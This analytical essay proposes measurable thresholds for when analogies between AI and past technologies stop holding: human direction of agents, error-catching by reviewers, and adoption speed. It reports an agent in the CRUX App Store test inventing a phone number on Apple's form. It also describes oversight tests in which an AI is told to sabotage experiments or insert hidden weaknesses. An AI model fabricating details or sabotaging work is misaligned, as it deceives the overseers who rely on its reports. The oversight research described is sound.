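The table fills in a stamp for the claim that AI's economic effects will take decades because organisations adopt it slowly. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor gave no probabilities for this forecast. They presented it as their view of the median outcome and tried to make predictions that would show whether AI was behaving like a normal technology. The cut-offs in the table are illustrative and are not theirs.

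| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Electric motors in American factories, from the 1880s to the 1920s |
| Target systems and settings | All AI systems in use up to 2046, in US organisations other than software firms and AI developers |
| Shared fact | Organisations take decades to rearrange their work around the technology, and they can't get most of its benefits until they do |
| Evidence and its date | 25.0% of firms had used AI in the past two weeks (November 2026); workers spent 5.3% of their hours using generative AI (August 2026) |
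| Conclusion | AI won't add more than one percentage point a year to US labour productivity growth over any five years |
| Forecast period | December 2026 to December 2046 |
| Indicator | Share of US work hours spent using generative AI |
| Threshold | 10% in two successive surveys before the end of 2029 |
| Next review date | June 2027 |

Filling in the stamp narrows the claim. "Decades" becomes 20 years, the least the plural allows. The claim now excludes software firms because some have already reorganised, although the survey of hours includes them and so slightly overstates use elsewhere. "Economic effects" becomes a productivity figure of one percentage point a year, more than double what the executives in the four-country survey expected over the next three years. Someone who meant a different effect, such as lost jobs, would need a different conclusion and probably a different threshold.

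Time spent using AI is an imperfect indicator of reorganisation, because people can use it for many hours in a firm that has not reorganised, but no official survey counts reorganised firms.

### How likely are the facts to last?

The persistence premise is easier to judge in parts. The forecast above needs three facts to stay true until 2046. Established organisations must still take decades to rearrange their work, they must not lose most of their business to new companies built around AI, and AI must have no quick way of raising productivity without reorganisation. Suppose someone gives these facts chances of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 of lasting. If they are independent, the chance that all three last is

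0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504

Each fact will probably last, but it is about even odds whether all of them will.

Even if the facts are not independent, the chance that all three last has limits. Their chances of failure are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If no two ever fail together, the chance that at least one fails is 0.6, so the chance that all three last is 0.4. If the two safer facts fail only when the weakest also fails, the chance that all three last is 0.7, the same as for the weakest fact alone. A great advance in AI would threaten all three at once, so their failures would probably overlap, and a figure between 0.5 and 0.7 seems more reasonable than one below 0.5.

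The result is the chance that the analogy will still support its conclusion in 2046, not the chance that the conclusion is true.

It also helps to convert each chance into a yearly one. If the risk is the same every year, a fact with a 0.95 chance of lasting one more year has only a 0.36 chance of lasting 20. A 0.9 chance of lasting 20 years implies about a 1 in 190 chance of failing in any given year. That is a lot of confidence to have in anything about AI, and many people who would readily say 0.9 might not accept 1 in 190.

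### When will a trend reach its threshold?

Some facts depend on a quantity that grows steadily. If it doubles every D months, has the value C now, and the threshold is T, the time left is

D × log₂(T/C)

The logarithm counts the doublings needed. A tenfold rise takes 3.32 doublings, so at four months each it takes about 13 months.

The answer depends heavily on which doubling time someone uses. In a January update of its time horizons, METR (2026) published several doubling times, each fitted to models released since a different year.

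| Models included | Doubling time | Time for a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 21 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days (interval 107 to 161) | 14 months (12 to 18) |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 10 months |

The current value could also be off by a factor of 2.3, ErnestScribbler found, which is 1.2 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, an error that large would move the date by about five months in either direction.

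The formula also requires the doubling time to stay constant, which is another persistence premise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If a quantity that had been doubling every four months sped up by the same factor, a tenfold rise would take less than seven months, or between four and ten across the interval. The rise could also take longer than the formula predicts. Fithian found that extra length adds little difficulty for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, and models passed through that range after 2023, so a trend fitted to those years may be too fast for longer tasks.

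The threshold in the date stamp comes from the trend in adoption. The share of work hours spent using AI has risen from 4.1 to 5.3 per cent since 2024, which implies a doubling time of about five and a half years. At that rate the share would reach half of all hours in about 2044, which fits the claim reasonably well. Using the spring reading of 6.3 per cent instead gives a doubling time of about three years and a date in the mid-2030s. A single quarter's change in one survey thus moves the date by eight years or more. Both dates may be too early, because growth usually slows as a technology nears its ceiling.

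A threshold of 10 per cent by the end of 2029 separates the two cases, because the share would reach it in 2031 on the slower trend and in 2028 on the faster one. Requiring two successive surveys guards against another reading like the one in the spring.

### What stale evidence costs

If a quantity doubles every four months, its current value is about eight times a year-old figure. At the rates above, a year-old figure for work hours would be too low by only an eighth to a fifth. A report that combines the two kinds of figure, as many do, may be nearly right about adoption but badly wrong about ability.

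An estimate of the growth rate can also become outdated. Cotra based the January 2026 forecast of a 24-hour time horizon mainly on the long-run trend, which implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. With METR's 131-day doubling time, the starting value of about five hours would have grown to about 40, which was Cotra's 80th percentile. The starting value was only weeks old, but most of the difference came from using a growth rate based on a trend going back to 2019.

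Evidence may also change because researchers change how they measure it. METR's January update raised its estimate for GPT-5 from 138 minutes to 214 because METR had changed its tasks and software. That was enough to move the same model past a three-hour threshold. In March, METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. An entry for evidence should therefore give the version of the measure as well as the date when researchers collected the data. METR makes this easy for time horizons by publishing a dated list of the models it has added and the corrections it has made.

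The right interval between reviews depends on how fast the indicator moves and how long people need to respond. Dewar links signposts to warning times in the 2002 book. If a response takes L months to prepare, people have to start when the quantity is at

T / 2^(L/D)

If a response takes a year and the quantity doubles every four months, the response must start when the quantity is at an eighth of the level that causes concern. For work hours, it can start at about 80 to 90 per cent of that level, so waiting is much less risky. The date stamp still includes a review after six months, because AI that improves nearly threefold in that time might remove an obstacle to adoption before any change appears in the survey of hours.

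### Are the numbers only guesses?

The chances of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 are guesses, because nobody has a large set of similar technologies to show how often slow adoption lasts 20 years. Multiplying them gives a fourth guess that looks more precise than it is. *Reflections* recounts that the medical officials of 1976 thought it unprofessional to put numbers on judgments that had no scientific basis, especially in front of laymen, who might misunderstand them. Sencer was proud of having refused to give Ford a figure.

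Neustadt and Fineberg reply that a number lets people compare their judgments. If one adviser says 2 per cent and another says 20, somebody will ask why, and both will have to give their reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor could fill in the stamp together with the AI Futures Project and perhaps agree on most of it. They would disagree about how likely better AI is to leave the obstacles to adoption in place, and they could then argue about the evidence on that point.

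Rough guesses can also show which fact matters most, because the joint chance can never exceed the lowest chance of any single fact. If the 0.7 in the example fell to 0.3, the analogy would probably expire before 2046 however safe the other facts were. Lowering the 0.9 to 0.8 would only reduce the joint chance from 0.50 to 0.45. So researchers' time is usually best spent studying the fact with the lowest chance, and a rough ranking of the three is enough to identify it.

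People who still dislike probabilities can leave them out, since every field in the date stamp can be filled in without one. Neustadt and Fineberg recommend Alexander's question as the nearest substitute. The stamp does need a threshold, though. Cotra could see after seven weeks that a forecast was too low because it gave a number and a date, whereas "a pandemic is possible" was as true in August 1976 as in March.

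It is harder to tell whether any of this leads to better decisions. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works, and they suggest judging it by whether planners find it useful. Their own method had passed that test in parts of the Army. The test is weak, because planners may like a method that doesn't improve their plans. Date stamps allow a stricter test, in which someone collects a few hundred of them, waits for the forecast periods to end, and counts how often facts given a 0.7 chance of lasting had lasted.

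## Which observable changes would show that a shared fact has lapsed?

To be useful, a date stamp needs an indicator that tracks the shared fact itself and a threshold that marks the level at which that fact stops supporting the conclusion. That level depends on the conclusion being drawn, so each of the three facts behind the comparison with past technologies needs its own threshold.

### Whether people direct the work

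If AI is a tool, its users choose its effects. That conclusion weakens as agents do more work with no human input between the assignment and the result. The indicator should be the share of agents' running time without human input, because a count of tasks gives long and short tasks equal weight. Suppose users guide an agent through 990 one-minute tasks and leave it alone on ten five-hour tasks. They have guided 99 per cent of the tasks but only about a quarter of the running time. A reasonable threshold is half, beyond which most of an agent's running time is unguided. AI companies hold most of the logs and could publish this figure without revealing users' requests.

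Agents with access to their owners' accounts can also act without being asked. The indicator is the share of their consequential actions that nobody requested, where an action is consequential if it spends money, sends a message in someone's name or changes records that other people use. Companies that sell personal agents could measure this.

Suppose laws and safeguards aimed at users would prevent 90 per cent of harm if users chose every action. If agents start a share x of the actions, and these are as risky as the rest, the share of harm that gets through is

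1 − 0.9 × (1 − x)

The share of harm that gets through is 10 per cent when x is zero and 19 per cent when x is a tenth. That is nearly double, so a tenth is a sensible threshold. The same change in x would matter less if the rules were weak to begin with. If they prevented only half of the harm, the share getting through would rise from 50 to 55 per cent.

Chan and colleagues propose that AI companies list the actions their AI systems may take, such as changing production code, starting training runs or opening sensitive systems, and the human approval each one needs. Permissions change before practice does, so an increase in the number of actions that need no approval is an early sign that human direction is weakening. But the list doesn't show how often agents use these permissions. It can also suggest more oversight than there is, because managers may grant exceptions easily or approve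 requests without thinking about them.

### Whether people catch errors

If reviewers check a share c of the output and catch a share d of the faults in what they check, they catch c × d of all the faults. One half is a natural threshold, because below it most faults reach the people who rely on the output, and checking no longer explains why errors do little harm.

Firms can measure coverage from their review records if the records distinguish approvals people give from those agents give in their name. Detection is harder to measure because nobody has a list of the faults that everyone missed. A firm or an outside auditor can measure it by planting known faults in ordinary output, sending that output through the usual review, and counting how many the reviewers catch. It then removes the rest before they do damage.

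The test needs a fair number of planted faults. If reviewers catch 12 out of 20, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39 to 78 per cent. If they catch 60 out of 100, the range narrows to between about 50 and 69. The result also gives an estimate of how many real faults reviewers missed. If they catch 60 per cent of the planted faults and find 27 real ones, they have probably missed about 18, as long as the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones. The planted faults should therefore copy mistakes that the firm's AI has actually made, in roughly the same proportions. The 39 per cent detection rate in Dissanayake's laboratory experiment would fail the threshold even if reviewers read every output, but that experiment used only faults that the supplied tests had missed.

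Chan and colleagues suggest a similar test for AI companies. A company would instruct an AI to sabotage experiments, insert hidden weaknesses into code or manipulate evaluation results inside a copy of the company's systems, then report the percentage of attempts its oversight caught. The test wouldn't show whether an AI would try such things unprompted, and a copy is less realistic than live work.

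Faults found after the output has taken effect are a later sign. Chan and colleagues want companies to look for them by randomly sampling AI-written code changes, data analyses and training logs, and recording what kind of human review each one had, any defects, how serious they were and when somebody found them. Breaking the results down by level of review would also suggest how much the review achieved. The method works better for code than for scientific analysis, where experts may disagree about what counts as a defect and may take years to notice one.

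### Whether adoption is still slow

The forecast that AI will take decades to change the economy assumes a long delay between the release of a capability and its routine use in work where mistakes are serious, such as diagnosis or lending. Statistical agencies and professional bodies could list the capabilities released each year and ask organisations annually which ones they use every week for such work. A capability might count as routine in a sector once a quarter of the sector's organisations use it that often.

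Five years is a reasonable threshold for the delay between a capability's release and its routine use. If the delay were shorter, anything released by 2030 would be in routine use by 2035, more than a decade before the forecast ends in 2046. One sector might be a special case, so two sectors other than software should cross the threshold before anyone treats the fact as lapsed. The survey also has to track capabilities that nobody adopts. Any 2026 capability in routine use by 2028 must have taken two years or less, so averaging only the adopted capabilities would make adoption look fast even if most capabilities had not been adopted.

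Organisations can use AI every week without changing how they arrange their work, so a second indicator should measure reorganised production. It would be the share of workers outside the software industry whose employers report that they have removed, merged or reordered steps because AI does part of the work. The Census Bureau already surveys firms about AI and could ask them about these changes.

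The history of electric motors suggests a threshold. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped (logistic) curve, on which the time from a share p to one half is

ln[(1 − p)/p] / r

where r is the rate of spread. David's figures for factory motors make r about 0.15 a year. At that rate it takes 15 years to go from 10 per cent to half. If a tenth of workers outside software were in reorganised firms by 2030, half would be by 2045, even if AI spread no faster than motors did. So a tenth by the end of 2030 should count as a lapse. The calculation is rough, because factories often installed motors years before they reorganised.

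### Early signs and late ones

In the 2025 World Bank talk, Narayanan paired each stage of a technology's spread with a way of measuring it. Benchmarks measure new methods, and uplift studies measure how much new products help the people using them. Surveys show early adoption, and economic statistics show whether organisations have adapted. Benchmarks change first and economic statistics last, but the statistics measure something much closer to what the forecast is about. The table sorts the indicators for the three facts in a similar way.

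| Indicator | Fact | Who could measure it | Moves before, during or after the lapse | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequential actions that agents may take without approval | Direction | Firms that run agents | Before | Any addition prompts an early review |
| Running time with no human input | Direction | AI companies | During | Half |
| Consequential actions that agents start | Direction | Sellers of personal agents | During | A tenth |
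| Share of faults caught (c × d) | Checking | Firms and auditors, with planted errors | During | Below half |
| Faults found after the output took effect | Checking | Firms and their insurers | After | None; a test of the other indicators |
| Delay from release to routine use | Adoption | Statistical agencies, professional bodies | Before | Under five years in two sectors other than software |
| Workers in reorganised firms outside software | Adoption | Statistical agencies | During | A tenth by the end of 2030 |

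Chan and colleagues warn that many of their metrics are late signs, which may look worrying only when there is little time left to act. But early signs often show only that a lapse has become possible. Narayanan and Kapoor call the capability thresholds they want to monitor "necessary but not always sufficient" for AI to have large effects.

Gains in capability seem to come before adoption, since a firm can't rebuild its work around something AI can't do. But checking can decline without any such gain. A firm can stop reading its agents' code while the code is still poor, and a monitor that tracked only what agents can do would give no warning. It is better to measure the share of faults caught, because a fall in that share is enough by itself to show that the shared fact has lapsed.

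A large change can also barely show up in the metrics. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI research that is almost entirely automated but still has to wait for people to choose its direction. Automating that last step could speed up progress dramatically while hardly moving the metrics.

### The proposals so far

Chan and colleagues' March 2026 paper has the most detailed proposals, with 14 metrics for AI companies' own research. Five come from experiments, two from staff surveys, three from monitoring work as it happens, and four from company records such as headcount. One survey would ask staff, for each major decision, whether AI had proposed the options, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged. Another metric is computing costs as a percentage of all research spending, which should rise as AI replaces researchers but would also rise if the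 company trained bigger models.

Chan and colleagues divide the work of collecting the metrics among three groups. Companies would track their staff's time, AI's part in major decisions and the permission lists, which the researchers consider the easiest ways to start measuring oversight. Governments would set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry. Non-profits and other outsiders would estimate what they can from public sources. The metrics cover only the companies that build AI, so they don't measure how fast hospitals or law firms adopt it.

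Narayanan and Kapoor announced a different plan in September 2025. They run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents on standard tests, and wanted to make it an early-warning system that would show when agents had become capable enough to have large effects in particular fields. They meant it to establish what was already true, not to make predictions.

In 2026 they and their colleagues added a second tool, CRUX, which gives agents a few long, messy real-world tasks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes the first task, in which an agent wrote a simple breathing-exercise app and took it through Apple's review into the App Store. Writing and submitting the app took 45 minutes and cost $25. Checking over ten days whether Apple had approved it cost about $975 more.

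People stepped in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent could not find a password it had been given earlier. The logs also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form, which no one noticed until later. The team told Apple about the results four weeks before publishing them, because agents might soon submit apps in large numbers.

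According to MINT's newsletter *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), CRUX planned a new test every month or two and had published two by the end of July. Kapoor and colleagues announced their research organisation STABL in November and said it would run such tests frequently and gather evidence on how fast AI is spreading, which the leaderboard couldn't measure.

The AI 2027 team and Narayanan and Kapoor also promised to work on metrics together, and their 2025 joint statement in Asterisk said they were already developing some that would show which of their two futures was arriving. Since then, each side has mostly published separately. In the AI 2027 team's own scoring of its scenario, discussed in a comment thread on the blog Second Thoughts, events had moved at 65 per cent of the predicted pace overall. AI companies' revenue was at 80 per cent of the prediction, but the boost that AI gives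 to research was at only 17 per cent. A supporter of the scenario could cite the revenue figure and a sceptic the research figure, both from the same scoring.

More data may not end the argument. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where experts disagreed about how far AI research would be automated. Because the two camps made different assumptions about how that research works, each could fit the same new evidence into its own view. The three shared facts should be easier to settle, because people who disagree about what AI will be like in 2035 can still agree on whether a reviewer caught a planted error.

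### How indicators mislead

A demonstration of what AI can do is easily mistaken for evidence of what it usually does. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent chose its own research questions and wrote five papers with no research input from people. This shows that agents can start research, but it hardly changes the share of research they start. Even here, the one or two sentences that set the research area affected the kind of research the agent produced, and AI reviewers rated the papers low on novelty.

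A demonstration is also weak evidence of reliability unless the people who ran it report how many attempts they made. A system that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Kirgis and colleagues make this point about AI-written papers that pass peer review, since a developer can submit many and mention only the acceptances. The App Store test may have been a fair warning, but the number of new apps in May was still well below its 2016 peak.

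Measures also become less informative when people have a reason to improve them. Kapoor and colleagues point out that any task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough for developers to train on. Coverage has the same weakness. If a firm rewards its staff for reviewing everything, they may raise coverage by approving changes faster, and catch fewer errors as a result. Unannounced planted errors would reveal this drop in detection, and they are harder to game because reviewers don't know which errors were planted.

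Scores can also jump without any change in the model. MINT reports that OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent by changing two settings used to run the test. Those changes alone would have taken the score past a 30 per cent threshold.

The changes that matter most may happen where outsiders can't see them. Toner and colleagues warn that AI research could speed up enormously inside companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems were in use. They found that evidence about the automation of AI research depended almost entirely on what companies chose to release. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, for example, used previously unpublished internal data. According to MINT, Claude writes over 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merges into its products, but that figure doesn't show how much of the code people read.

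Company figures may also be biased. Chan and colleagues note that a company might understate its automation because it fears government intervention, and suggest that outside organisations collect some of the data. California already requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, but Toner and colleagues say that the early transparency laws don't focus on how automated the research is. A date stamp can allow for missing figures by including a rule that if a company has published none by the review date, the fact counts as unknown for that company and the analogy no longer covers it. The rule is cautious, but without it a company could keep a reassuring analogy in use by publishing nothing.

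Even with good data, people can move a threshold once they have seen the result. Kirgis and colleagues guarded against this by surveying twelve collaborators before running their test of AI agents as researchers. The median forecast gave the agents' papers a 30 per cent chance of earning at least a weak acceptance, and both papers failed. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, but they didn't. Because those answers are on record, nobody in the group can easily claim that the engineering was always going to be the easy part. CRUX also wants "adversarial collaborators" on future teams, and forecasts from people who expect opposite results would be even harder to explain away.

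Some lapses reverse. In public software projects, the share of merged agent-written changes that no person had reviewed fell sharply between mid-2025 and early 2026. If a stamp used a single threshold, small changes in the measurements might switch checking from lapsed to restored and back again. Two thresholds would prevent that. Checking could count as lapsed when reviewers catch less than 50 per cent of faults, and as restored only when they catch more than 60. The ten-point gap is about the margin of error in a test with 100 planted faults. Firms might also bring checking back after an expensive mistake and later relax it, so a restored fact needs a new stamp and an early review date.

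### Four responses to a lapse

Suppose someone argues that contract-drafting programs need no special rules because lawyers check the drafts just as they check a junior colleague's work. A test with planted errors then finds that lawyers catch only 30 per cent of them.

The simplest response is to drop the conclusion. Contract programs might still be safe enough without special rules, but someone would have to show that by measuring how often their drafts are wrong and what the mistakes cost.

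A second response is to narrow the conclusion to the places where the fact still holds. If lawyers at large firms catch 70 per cent of the faults and those at small firms catch 20 per cent, the argument still works for large firms. But if the conclusion is narrowed every time it fails in a sector, it can never be proved wrong, and it may become useless while it still covers some sectors. If small firms draft most contracts, for example, a conclusion about large firms is little help to a regulator.

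Lifts may offer another analogy. Nobody checks each journey. Passengers rely on periodic inspections, which work because a lift behaves next month much as it did on the day of the inspection. That comparison might suit a contract program that its developer seldom changes, but it would be a poor guide to one whose underlying model is replaced every few months. The new analogy also depends on a shared fact, which needs its own date stamp.

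The remaining response is to make the fact true again. A law could require a qualified lawyer to review every contract, and the profession's regulator could plant errors to test the reviews. In the joint statement in Asterisk, both sides agreed on a similar rule for much higher stakes, that current AI systems should not have autonomous control of critical systems, including nuclear weapons, data centres and government decisions. The AI 2027 side added that people might hand over important responsibilities later, once someone had rigorously shown that the AI systems were safe. Until then, the rule would keep people in charge of the critical systems however capable the AI became.

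Whether people direct AI, check its work and adopt it slowly is partly up to them, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept when they call their thesis "as much a prescription as a prediction". By contrast, no law could have made sunlight travel in straight lines for Galileo. Restoring a fact can mean giving up AI's benefits, as it would if a government kept adoption slow by banning AI from most workplaces.

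Facts that people keep true by choice are also easy to misuse in an argument. If lawyers check contracts only because the law requires it, their checking is no reason to repeal the law.
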